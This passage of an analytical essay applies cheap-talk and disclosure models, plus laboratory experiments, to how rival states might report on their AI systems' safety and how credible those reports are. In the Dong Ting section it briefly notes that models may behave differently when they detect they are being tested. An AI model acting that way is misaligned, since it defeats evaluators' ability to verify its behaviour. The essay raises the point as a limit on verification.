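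B's own intelligence can leave it worse off. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the truth is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the sender wants an action 1/3 above it. If the receiver has no other source, the sender honestly reports a 0 and lumps the other two values together. If the receiver also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, a sender who sees a 0 knows that the signal will probably move the receiver's action back towards the truth, so exaggerating is less likely to push the action above what the sender wants. The sender's expected loss from exaggerating is then less than half its loss from honesty, and communication breaks down. The receiver's average loss rises from 0.042 without the signal to 0.071 with it.

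In this model the signal corrects B's estimate, but A suffers no penalty for having lied. B's spies deter lies more effectively if A expects to suffer when they catch it lying.

### Inflated claims

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost could be a penalty if the lie happens to be discovered, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Each further bit of exaggeration adds more to this cost than the last. Almost every sender then claims to be better than it is, and the receiver allows for this.

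In the running example, suppose lying reduces A's payoff by five times the square of the exaggeration. Every A with a score below about 0.84, except those with the least safe systems, then exaggerates by roughly 0.1. An A with a score of 0.5 claims 0.6, and B subtracts 0.1 and concedes 0.5. The exaggeration reduces A's payoff by 0.05 without raising the concession above A's true score. But if A had honestly claimed 0.5, B would still have subtracted 0.1 and conceded 0.4.

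Every A with a true score above 0.84 claims a perfect score, since it can't claim more, and B concedes 0.92 to all of them. If the penalty for lying were only a fifth as large, every A above about 0.30 would claim a perfect score. B would then learn little from a perfect claim, but could still work out the true score behind a lower one.

Kartik shows that cheap talk and verifiable disclosure are the two ends of a scale of lying costs. In his model, the sender can also be vague or silent. If the conflict of interest is large, very high lying costs lead to unraveling, and costs close to zero lead to messages that reveal nothing.

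### What a lie costs a state

When a state lies to other states, the main consequence may be that they don't believe its next statement. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) notes that costless threats sometimes have no effect on a determined adversary, but that scholars have found several ways in which even private talks between adversaries can change beliefs. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) describes one of these, treating diplomacy as cheap talk that states repeat indefinitely. In this model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to be honest now, so that others believe them when it matters more.

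Researchers disagree about how much states' reputations matter. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) finds statistically that a state's past actions are closely linked to whether others later start disputes with it. Both works study conduct in conflicts, so they bear only indirectly on whether a false safety report would do lasting damage. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, observes that direct sanctions for breaking international law are rare and that the case for compliance often depends on a vague estimate of reputational costs.

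### When honesty pays

Suppose a false report gains A an amount G. With probability q, the exposure probability, B later learns the truth, and A loses L. On average a lie is worth G − qL, so honesty pays when

q ≥ G/L

If L is five times G, A does better by being honest when q is at least 0.2. Delay raises this threshold. If exposure comes after three years, and A discounts the loss by a tenth for each year, A counts only 0.9³, or 73%, of L, and the threshold becomes 0.2/0.73, or about 0.27. If A's leaders also see an even chance that they will have left office by then, and don't care what happens to their successors, the threshold doubles to about 0.55.

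The formula assumes that A keeps G after exposure. This holds if, for example, B postponed a training run for a year because of A's report, since B can't get that year back. If B could take its concession back, A would lose G as well after exposure, and the threshold without delay would fall from 0.2 to 1/6.

### What could expose a false AI report

If A releases a model's weights, anyone can test the model, so the chance q that a false claim about a repeatable test is exposed is close to 1, and exposure could come within weeks. Claims about closed models are harder to check, but outsiders may learn something when an open model with similar abilities appears. A could still reply that its own system was different.

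People who work for A may reveal what it has withheld. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) recounts how four employees of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline told the American government about two internal studies of the diabetes drug Avandia. Outside researchers published evidence of the drug's risks to the heart in 2007, and in 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about those risks. With a five-year delay like this one, the threshold in the example would be 0.34.

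Under American law, people who report fraud against the government also receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case. B can't easily copy this, because A would treat an engineer who took B's money as a spy.

Incidents abroad are harder for A to conceal than incidents at home, because A doesn't control the investigation when an exported system fails in B or in a third country. A military system that A keeps at home may cause no visible incident until a war, so q is probably lowest for the systems that worry B most.

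B may discover a lie through espionage without anyone else learning of it. If B has to stay quiet to protect its source, A loses B's trust but keeps everyone else's, so L is smaller than if the lie became public.

Several weak sources of exposure can add up. If a leak and an incident each have a 10% chance of exposing the lie, and B's spies have a 5% chance, the total chance of exposure, q, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 23%, assuming the three are independent. That is enough to deter A if exposure is quick, but not if it takes three years.

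The probability of exposure also depends on whether anyone investigates. Marinovic and Varas extend their model to include a whistle-blower who must spend resources to investigate and earns a reward for proving concealment. Some concealment then remains however large the penalty, because nobody would spend resources investigating firms that never hid anything. Similarly, if B came to trust A completely and cut its monitoring budget, A would have more reason to lie.

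### "We did not know" and "our test was different"

Exposure usually shows that a report was wrong without showing that A lied. A can often plausibly say that its testers missed the problem. It can also say that it tested an earlier version or used another method.

These excuses reduce L. Suppose later evidence contradicts 30 of A's reassuring reports, of which 10 were lies and 20 were honest mistakes. If B can't tell them apart, it should put the chance that any one of them was a lie at a third. If B scales its response accordingly, L falls from 5G to about 1.7G, and the threshold for honesty rises from 0.2 to 0.6. B could respond more harshly, but then it would punish honest mistakes too, and A might stop publishing anything that could turn out to be wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

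A can make its reports more believable by giving up some excuses in advance. If A states the version, the date and the method, it can't later claim to have meant another test. The excuse "We did not know" is harder to rule out, because B would need records of what A's officials had seen to disprove it.

A may also sincerely use a different standard. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studies senders who are penalized for departing from a private benchmark, such as an auditor's internal score, instead of from the truth. The receiver can't see the benchmark. Even a small penalty can support reports that reveal almost everything, because senders inflate their numbers so much that the differences between good and bad cases become much larger than the distortions from their benchmarks. This requires room to inflate, which A wouldn't have on a pass/fail form. Bertomeu also warns that stricter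 compliance with a private benchmark can pass its errors on to the receiver. If A's officials must follow a national checklist exactly, B may learn much more about the checklist than about the system.

### Outside evidence can make A say less

A high probability of exposure discourages lies, but it can also discourage voluntary disclosure. In the earlier case, A can't lie, and proving its score lowers its payoff by d = 0.1. Suppose an outside source reveals x with probability q after A has decided whether to publish.

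If A publishes, it gets x − d. If it stays silent, it gets x when the source reveals the score and v otherwise, where v is B's estimate of a silent A. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − q)(x − v) is at least d. Since v is half the cutoff, as before,

x\* = 2d/(1 − q)

| Exposure probability q | A publishes scores above | Chance that B never learns the score | B's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
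| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | never publishes | 20% | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | never publishes | 10% | 0.025 |

If the source works half the time, A hides twice as many scores. The source reveals half of those, so B remains uninformed as often as before, but about a wider range of scores. In this example, B would be better off with no source than with one that works less than 96% of the time. A gains from the source because it pays for proof less often.

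Economists have found stronger effects of this kind in banking. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) models investors who will withdraw their money unless they think a bank is worth more than some threshold, and the average bank is worth less. With no outside information, the sound banks prove their value, and investors withdraw from the rest. If a regulator will publish a stress test after the banks decide whether to disclose, the strongest banks expect an impressive result, so they stay silent to avoid the cost of disclosure. Because some silent banks are now strong, investors judge silence less harshly, and somewhat weaker banks stay silent too. Quigley and Walther call this "reverse unraveling". A slightly more informative stress test can make banks suddenly disclose much less.

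The strongest banks stay quiet only when they gain little from looking excellent rather than good. A might be in that position if B's concession levels off once A seems safe enough. The model also assumes that banks decide before they know the outside result. But A can often wait for a leak and then publish a rebuttal, which should weaken the effect.

The 2024 version of *Inside and outside information* advises regulators to aim for "public speech and private silence", meaning tests that give firms a reason to keep quiet. In a banking panic, silence from strong banks protects weak ones from a run. B doesn't want to protect an unsafe A, so the advice doesn't apply here.

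Better-informed receivers may get more or less disclosure, depending on why senders stay silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that managers disclose less to better-informed investors when disclosure is costly. When managers may have no information to disclose, they disclose more to better-informed investors, who are better at spotting managers who are hiding something. If the same holds for states, A would disclose more to a B with better intelligence about tests that B isn't sure took place, and less about a military system that B knows A has tested.

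### When no news is good news

Silence can become reassuring if bad news tends to come out. Suppose B sees a 30% chance that A's system has a serious flaw. If it has one, there is a 40% chance each year that a leak or an accident reveals it. After a year in which nothing comes out, B should lower its estimate to 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. After three such years it should be about 8%. (The numbers are invented, and assume that A's own silence tells B nothing.)

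In Marinovic and Varas's model, managers must pay to disclose good news but can disclose bad news for free. Bad news may also come out on its own, and a manager who has hidden it then risks a heavy fine. Investors come to see silence as a good sign, so managers with good news disclose it less often, paying to do so only when investors badly undervalue the firm.

In equilibrium, managers with bad news reveal it only some of the time, once the share price has fallen far enough. If they all revealed it immediately, investors would take silence as proof of good news, and a manager with bad news could pass for one with good news by saying nothing.

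Firms may welcome the risk of a fine for hiding bad news, because it lets them signal good news by staying silent, without revealing trade secrets. Marinovic and Varas suggest that strict legal liability is especially useful where information is sensitive. Similarly, A could reassure B without publishing military details. But this works only if bad news is likely to come out and A would suffer when it did. If neither is true of a secret military system, years of silence about it should reassure B very little.

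### Claims that B can partly check

Many claims about AI fall between proof and cheap talk. For example, an auditor might confirm that A's evidence meets some minimum standard without showing B the evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies such cases when the sender also secretly decides how thoroughly to investigate.

In a version of his example for A and B, everyone initially believes there is a 25% chance that A's system is safe. A's payoff depends on how confident B ends up that the system is safe. It is 0 if B's confidence is below 40%, 1 if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and 3 if it is 80% or higher. Investigating doesn't reduce A's payoff. If B could see how A investigated, A would choose a test that leaves B either certain that the system is unsafe or 80% confident that it is safe. B would end up 80% confident 31% of the time, so A's average payoff would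 be 0.94.

But B can't see the investigation. Suppose the only certificate available shows that A's evidence supports at least 50% confidence. A would be tempted to make the test slightly easier so that more systems earned the certificate. B foresees this and takes the certificate to mean exactly 50% confidence. A might as well run a test that only just meets the standard, and A's average payoff is 0.5.

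Adding a certificate that requires 90% confidence raises A's average payoff to 0.83. A earns this certificate less often, 28% of the time, but B believes it. The stricter certificate works much like a promise to investigate properly, which B would not otherwise believe. Escudé proves more generally that making claims more verifiable in the right way is equivalent to giving the sender more power to commit itself. But the sender must be able to prove something better than what the receiver already believed. Otherwise, more verifiability may hurt the sender, because the receiver may stop believing honest claims of ignorance.

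This gives A a selfish reason to accept checks that make its reports harder to falsify. B's preferences are more extreme. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove that the news is certainly good but can't prove any weaker claim. A would then investigate fully and reveal what it found, for an average payoff of 0.75.

That rule would probably fail for AI. Current tests can't prove a system safe, so A could never earn the certificate, and the rule would give A no reason to investigate. B would do better to require the highest level of confidence that testers can reach, and to raise the standard as their methods improve.

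## Reports read by rivals, allies and the public at once

So far B has been the only reader of A's reports, but A's allies and its own voters read them too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied how a second listener changes cheap talk. In their model, a sender knows which of two things is true and speaks to two receivers, each of whom then chooses between two actions. Neither receiver cares what the other does, but the sender cares what both do.

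With one listener, B can believe a claim made without evidence only if A would not gain by lying, whatever the tests showed. With two audiences, A considers its combined gain or loss from lying to both. A public statement can be truthful only if lying would not leave A better off overall, whether A is safe or unsafe.

### One statement, two listeners

A safe A gains 2 with B by telling the truth, because B then restrains itself, and 1 with an ally that goes on using A's systems. An unsafe A loses 3 with B by telling the truth. But it gains 2 with the ally, which sends engineers to help fix the problem. (The numbers are invented.)

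In private, A tells the ally the truth whether or not A is safe. B can't believe anything A tells it in private, since an unsafe A would claim to be safe. In public, a safe A gains 3 by being honest, but an unsafe A would get −3 + 2 = −1 by being honest, so it would lie. Both audiences know this and ignore the statement. Because B is listening too, the ally doesn't learn what it would have learned in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

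If the ally's reward rises to 4, an unsafe A gains 1 by admitting the problem publicly, so B can believe A's public statements, though still not the same statements made in private. B therefore benefits if A's ally rewards admissions more generously. B could also get this result without a more generous ally, by reducing what A loses from an admission from 3 to 2.

| Safe A's gain from the truth (with B, with ally) | Unsafe A's gain (with B, with ally) | Who can believe A in private | Can they believe A in public? |
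|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −3, 2 | Ally only | No |
| 2, 1 | −3, 4 | Ally only | Yes |
| 2, −1 | −3, 4 | Neither | Yes |
| 2, −1 | −3, 2 | Neither | No |

In the last two rows, the ally helps only states with problems. A safe A is therefore tempted to exaggerate its problems to the ally, while an unsafe A is tempted to hide them from B. If the ally's help is valuable enough, the two temptations cancel out when A reports publicly, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

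In their model, if A can be honest with each audience separately, it can also be honest in public, because a positive gain from each audience makes the total gain positive. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds exceptions when there are three kinds of sender instead of two.

Even when A could be honest in public, it may prefer to say nothing. In the third row of the table, if B would restrain itself and the ally would send help without any report, a safe A gets 2 instead of 1 by keeping quiet, and an unsafe A gets 4 instead of 1. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and can keep both from leaving by telling neither who will get it. In this position, B should infer nothing about A's safety from its refusal to comment.

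### Adding the voters

B reads A's report for weaknesses it could exploit, the ally reads it to decide whether it can rely on A's systems, and A's voters read it for signs of danger or for reassurance. If an unsafe A also lost 2 because its report frightened voters, its total gain from public honesty would fall from 1 to −1, even with the ally's reward at 4. Voters could instead increase the gain from honesty if they rewarded a government for admitting problems early. Iraq faced a similar difficulty before the 2003 war, when it had to reassure inspectors and deter Iran at the same time.

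Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement in treaty talks were public, the negotiators might only say what pleases their publics, and nothing of substance. A and B may therefore need a private channel, but only for subjects on which their interests are close enough for them to be honest in private. On other subjects, B does better to ask A to repeat its claims in front of A's allies.

It isn't clear that B would believe the public version. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play these games for money. In the subversion game, receivers whose interests matched the sender's acted on its message 97% of the time in private but only 22% in public, although senders still told the truth 80% of the time. In the game that corresponds to a generous ally, senders told the truth 92% of the time. The receiver in B's position should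 have believed every message, but believed only 17% of them. These receivers seem to have considered their own conflict with the sender but not the effect of the other listener. The students moved closer to the theory with practice, but governments would get less practice because they exchange safety reports much less often.

### Partial honesty and private details

A can also tell part of the truth. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) let the truth lie anywhere on a scale, as in the earlier example where A wants a level of access h above the one B prefers. If A cares equally about both audiences, a public statement works as if A were addressing a single listener whose gap with A is the average of the two audiences' gaps.

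If the gap is 0.3 with B and zero with the ally, A can privately tell the ally its exact score, x, but can't credibly tell B anything. In public the average gap is 0.15, so A can credibly say whether x is above or below 0.2. Going public therefore lowers B's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.043 and raises the ally's from zero to 0.043. If the gap with B were 0.5, the average would be 0.25, and neither B nor the ally would learn anything from a public statement.

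The gaps can also be in opposite directions. If A wants B to think its system is safer than it is, and wants the ally to think it is less safe than it is by the same amount, A can announce its exact score publicly and both can believe it, however large the gaps are.

Goltsman and Pavlov find that A can sometimes do better still by combining public and private messages. In a version of one of their examples, the gap is 0.25 with B and zero with the ally. A says publicly whether x is above or below 0.27. If x is below, A also tells the ally the exact score in private. If x is above, A tells the ally nothing more. With a score of 0.2, A could publicly claim to be above 0.27, but then it couldn't tell its ally the exact score, and this is enough to keep it honest.

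The arrangement is fragile because it requires the ally to ignore any further details A offers after a good public report, even though A and the ally have no conflict of interest. Close allies would probably talk anyway. B would then have to assume that A's public statement was meant only for B, and would stop believing it.

### When the audiences read a proof

Accounting researchers have studied the same problem for disclosures that readers can check. In Wagenhofer's (1990) model, investors and a competitor both read a firm's disclosure. Investors pay more for a firm with better news, while the competitor takes a hostile step if it believes the firm's value has reached a certain threshold. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates and extends this model.

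Let x now measure how reliably A's system does what its operators want. Greater reliability makes the system safer but also a better weapon. Allies reward A in proportion to x. If B's estimate of x reaches 0.5, B speeds up its own military programme, which lowers A's payoff by 0.4.

Full disclosure is always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model. With these numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which A stays silent when x is below 0.38 or between 0.50 and 0.78. Silence gives A a payoff of 0.38 and doesn't provoke B. At a score of 0.7, A would get only 0.3 by proving it, because B would react, so A stays silent. At 0.45, A can publish without provoking B, and at 0.9 it gains enough from its allies to accept B's reaction. A hides about two-thirds of all scores, and about 42% of the hidden scores are above 0.50.

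Suijs adds the fixed cost of disclosure from Verrecchia's model, which again rules out full disclosure. If that cost is 0.1 and B reacts only when its estimate reaches 0.55, A can stay silent whatever its score. Silence is worth 0.5 to A. Disclosing a score just under 0.55 would bring less than 0.45 after the fixed cost, and disclosing a perfect score would bring 0.5 after the fixed cost and the cost of B's reaction. In the earlier example, with the same fixed cost but no reaction from B, A hid only the lowest fifth of scores.

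Proof also reverses one of Farrell and Gibbons's results. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler 2008) shows that when the sender can certify its statements, it may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. Mutual discipline can't occur. When full revelation is possible only in private, the sender is always better off in public. So if A insists on publishing its test results, B should consider whether it would have learned more from a closed meeting.

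### Keeping quiet about another state's failure

Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), ask why the United States sometimes hid what it knew about other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, even though it was the strongest supporter of the rules against such programmes. They argue that exposing a violation can lead to more violations in two ways. Other governments may conclude that cheating is common and that nobody will think much worse of them for cheating too. A government that feels directly threatened may also arm itself in response.

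Using declassified documents, Carnegie and Carson find that American leaders obscured violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and would prompt other states to follow. When they thought they could still change the violator's behaviour, they shared the information to organise punishment and reassure other states.

If B discovers that A falsified a safety report, B may reason the same way. It might expose the lie if that would make A fix its system, but keep quiet if exposure would mainly lead a third state to abandon its own tests. A well-informed government's silence about A's report is therefore poor evidence that the report is true. The nuclear comparison is limited because the United States had a treaty system to protect, and governments will have less reason to hide AI violations while there are few rules to undermine. Even without a treaty, though, news of a violation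 could make other governments feel threatened.

Governments may also keep quiet to protect their sources. Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) finds that states gave more intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They warn that this confidentiality gives well-informed states subtle influence and conflicts with the aim of openness. An AI agency could offer the same protection, but states willing to share evidence about others may be much less willing to disclose their own failed tests.

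### What friendly institutes tell each other

Even friendly governments don't share everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell the international network of such institutes. At its first meeting, the network's members agreed to share research findings and evaluation results "as appropriate". Thurnherr asks whether a piece of information might contain company secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The answers sort it into three groups:

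| Proposal | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, risk estimates, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market |
| Withhold for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

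Nearly everything in the top row concerns how to test rather than how any particular system performed. An ally would most like to see results before a model's release, while it can still prepare. Thurnherr would withhold those results from the network, though an institute might share them with one trusted partner. Detailed methods are sensitive because instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability in a test could help someone misuse it. If allies are this cautious with each other, B should expect to receive standards and definitions long before results. Standards would still help B judge later reports.

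Companies are also an audience, and Thurnherr points out that they may stop giving an institute information it can't compel if it shares too much. A's institute may therefore withhold a good result from an ally just to keep its access to the next model.

Thurnherr also notes that leaks become more likely as more governments receive a report, which can affect honesty as well as secrecy. Going back to the first example, an unsafe A gains 2 by being honest with its allies and loses 3 if B finds out. If each ally has a 10% chance of leaking the report, A does better to be honest with up to ten allies. With eleven, the chance of a leak is 69%, and A would rather lie. (This assumes that the total reward from the allies stays at 2.)

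The three groups are one researcher's tentative proposal, not a record of what the institutes did. Thurnherr says the categories are broad and that the right choices will change if institutes gain legal powers over companies.

### One safety claim in two capitals

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how American and Chinese safety claims look to the other side. Her main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first made available only to selected institutions. Anthropic presented the restriction as responsible caution, but Dong sees American institutions writing the standards for American products, with little openness about who carried out the assessment. She also says that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records, and that terms such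 as "frontier threshold" have come to serve industrial policy.

According to Dong, Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Even a sincere open safety pledge does little to reassure Washington if no outsider can verify it, and each side's position hardens the other's.

Dong's description of the deadlock is convincing, because each government is discounting claims it can't check. Her evidence about American motives is weaker. A company worried about a model's cyber abilities would naturally give early access to organisations it knew and trusted, mostly in its own country or allied ones. A company trying to shut out Chinese competitors would choose much the same organisations. Beijing therefore can't infer the motive from who received access, and Dong concedes that the two motives are difficult to tell apart.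 She examines the American system in some detail but doesn't discuss how any Chinese model performed in tests. An article like hers also has several audiences, including officials in Beijing and readers abroad.

Dong argues that the two countries should build verification before they trust each other, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. She proposes repeatable tests by third parties, tamper-evident records of what a system did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. She accepts that governments will still argue over where to set red lines and where test data should come from, and that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

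Verification would reduce Washington's problem with pledges, and jointly designed tests would partly address Beijing's complaint about American standards. But verification would not remove either state's reasons for secrecy, because even a certificate that hides a model's weights can confirm that the model is able to write attack code.

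## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and silence

For unraveling to work, B has to treat A's silence as a sign of bad news, and A has to expect B to do so. Economists have tested both conditions by having volunteers play disclosure games for money. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) used almost the same game as the earlier example with five grades of safety.

In an experiment at Harvard Business School, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, each played 45 rounds of a disclosure game in pairs, for a total of 7,290 pairings. In each round, the computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report it truthfully or report nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true number, and senders earned more the higher the guess. In theory, as before, only a sender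 with a 1 stays silent.

Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 usually gained slightly by saying nothing. The senders seem to have understood this, because when the experimenters asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed, their answers were close to the truth.

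The results behind those silences actually averaged 1.73 for players who kept one role throughout and 1.80 for players who switched between roles, so receivers guessed about half a point too high. Guessing 1 every time, as in the theory, would also have been wrong, because only about half of the silences hid a 1 and about a third hid a 2. Receivers guessed too high because they believed that senders reported 2s about 27% of the time, when the real figure was about 42%. The more often senders hide middling results, the weaker silence is as evidence of a low one.

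Receivers also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Jin and colleagues estimate that most either allowed fully for the sender's motives or ignored them almost completely.

Neither higher stakes nor experience as a sender helped receivers. In an extra task, the experimenters multiplied the payments by ten, and receivers lost about as large a share of their possible earnings as before. Players who switched roles were no more suspicious as receivers than players who were never senders. The role-switching result is relevant to A and B because both send and receive safety reports. A government that hides its own mediocre results won't necessarily suspect its rival of doing the same.

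Farina and colleagues list eleven other experiments, including one by Farina and Leccese, in which senders also concealed more than the theory predicts.

### What feedback changed

Ninety of the Harvard players learned the secret number after every round, along with whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and what they themselves had earned. Over all 45 rounds, their average guess after silence was 1.90, and the true average was 1.68. The table compares them with the players who also switched roles but got no feedback:

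| Rounds | Guess after silence, no feedback | True average | Guess after silence, with feedback | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
| 16–30 | 2.25 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

With feedback, the error almost disappeared in the last 15 rounds. By then silence was worth about 1.5 to a sender, so senders no longer gained by hiding a 2. They moved towards reporting everything except 1s.

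Feedback works because, without it, a receiver who guesses 2.5 after every silence never finds out that this is too high. Receivers who learned that they had just guessed too high lowered their next guess after a silence. General information was much less useful. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the role-switching players how often players in their session had reported each number. This was enough to work out the right guess, but their guesses in the next five rounds did not improve.

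Even under these ideal conditions, the error lasted about thirty rounds. If A sent B two reports a year and B learned the truth immediately after each one, thirty rounds would take fifteen years. Jin and colleagues expect incomplete disclosure wherever feedback is slow or rare, as with houses and cars, which people buy too seldom to learn from experience. Safety reports between rivals are a more extreme case, because B may never learn what A withheld.

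### Vague reports

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested what happens when senders can be vague. They had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds with secret numbers from 0 to 5. A flexible rule let the sender report any range that contained the number, while a precise rule required the sender to give the exact number or say nothing.

Under the flexible rule, senders with a 3 most often reported "3 to 5", and senders with a 4 most often reported "4 to 5". As with Grossman's apples, the right response is to assume the lowest number in the range. Many receivers did so, but many others chose the midpoint. Deversi and colleagues classify 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the other 43% as naive, meaning that these receivers repeatedly chose the midpoint of a range or, after silence, the average of all the numbers.

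Those figures can go into the running example. Let n be the chance that B is naive. If A can only prove its exact score or stay silent, a naive B concedes 1/2 to a silent A and a sophisticated B concedes x\*/2. An A at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

x\* = n/2 + (1 − n)x\*/2, which gives x\* = n/(1 + n)

When n is 0.43, the cutoff is 0.30, so A would hide every serious problem (a score below 0.3) and publish everything else. If A may also report ranges, an A with a score of 0.6 does better by saying "at least 0.6" than by proving the exact figure, because a naive B then concedes 0.8 and a sophisticated B still concedes 0.6.

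Senders reported a number only 51.5% of the time under the precise rule, compared with 75% under the flexible rule. Under the precise rule, they nearly always hid a 0 or a 1, and hid a 2 more than half the time. Naive receivers' average error was still about a quarter of a point smaller than under the flexible rule. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. Across all receivers, the improvement was not statistically significant.

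It becomes significant if one leaves out senders who played badly, for instance by hiding a 5. Deversi and colleagues argue that the remaining senders are more like firms, which have more experience and more at stake. The same could be said of governments. But Deversi and colleagues decided to exclude the bad players after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the finding about naive receivers.

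### When suspicion leads to an unwelcome conclusion

Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested whether people are less suspicious of a message when suspicion would lead them to a conclusion they won't like. The 464 participants, in online sessions run from a Berlin laboratory, first took an intelligence test. Those assigned to receive messages then had to guess a number from 1 to 5 using messages that were true but often vague. The number was either the receiver's own rank on the test against four other people, with 1 the best, or a meaningless rank.

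The experimenters also varied the senders' incentives. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed a good rank, so a suspicious receiver should conclude that the true rank was the worst one the message allowed. Other senders earned more if the receiver guessed a bad rank, so a suspicious receiver should reach the flattering conclusion that the true rank was the best one allowed. The senders didn't know what the numbers meant, so they had no reason to be tactful.

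Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the receiver made the fully sceptical inference. When the sceptical inference was a bad rank, the average score was 0.58 if the rank was meaningless and 0.47 if it measured the receiver's intelligence. Receivers were least suspicious when the sceptical answer would have put them at or near the bottom. When the sceptical inference was a good rank, the average score was 0.64 for the meaningless rank and 0.69 for the intelligence rank, a difference that was not statistically significant. One explanation Hagenbach and Saucet offer is that receivers had already reached the limit of their ability to reason this way.

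The politics of B's leaders affect what they would rather not believe. A government that has just signed an agreement with A will not want to conclude that A is hiding a dangerous system, while one that wants to speed up its own programme may welcome that conclusion. The Berlin results support the worry that the first government will be too trusting more than the worry that the second will be too suspicious.

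However, receivers in the game could hardly be too suspicious. The message was always true, so the worst number a receiver could reasonably assume was the worst one the message allowed, which is also the right answer in theory. B can be much more suspicious, for example by deciding that A forged its results.

### The best results out of fifty

Farina and colleagues tested the theory of selective disclosure on 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw which it was, then drew 1, 3, 10 or 50 balls from it. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender could show the receiver either one ball or up to three. The receiver, who knew how many balls the sender had drawn, then estimated the chance that the urn was red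 on a scale from 0 to 100. The higher the estimate, the more the sender earned. For states A and B, a red urn corresponds to a safe system and the balls correspond to test results.

When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they hid about a third of them. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they showed almost as many as they were allowed and picked the best ones. On a scale where an A is 4 and a D is 1, the average grade of a report rose from about 2.3 without selection to between 3.2 and 3.6 with it.

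Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When the sender showed a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if it was one of fifty. The next table shows how far their average answer was above the best answer, given what senders really did:

| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Error after silence | Error after a full report |
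|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 3 | 15 points | −3 points |
| 10 | 1 | (almost no silence) | 12 points |
| 50 | 1 | (almost no silence) | 10 points |
| 10 | 3 | (almost no silence) | 5 points |
| 50 | 3 | (almost no silence) | 11 points |

A full report is one with as many balls as the rules allowed. The errors of −3 and of 5 for three balls out of ten could be chance. Receivers' mistakes about silence and about hand-picked evidence were roughly similar in size. Selection did more damage overall because it affected nearly every report from a large pool, while receivers saw silence only about a third of the time when there was nothing to select from.

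With three balls shown, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's answer was 0.59 for a pool of three balls, 0.62 for ten and 0.15 for fifty. The theory predicts 0.70, 0.85 and 0.24. Someone who interpreted the same reports perfectly would have reached 0.73, 0.82 and 0.39. The receivers got little of the predicted benefit from the pool of ten and nearly all of the predicted harm from the pool of fifty.

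These players also had thorough feedback. After each of 30 rounds they learned the colour of the urn and saw all the balls the sender had drawn. The errors in the table come from the last 15 rounds. The evidence was noisier than at Harvard, which may explain why feedback helped less. A yellow urn sometimes produces several As, so a receiver can misread a report and still turn out to be right, and AI safety tests are noisy in the same way.

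### Senders who would rather not deceive

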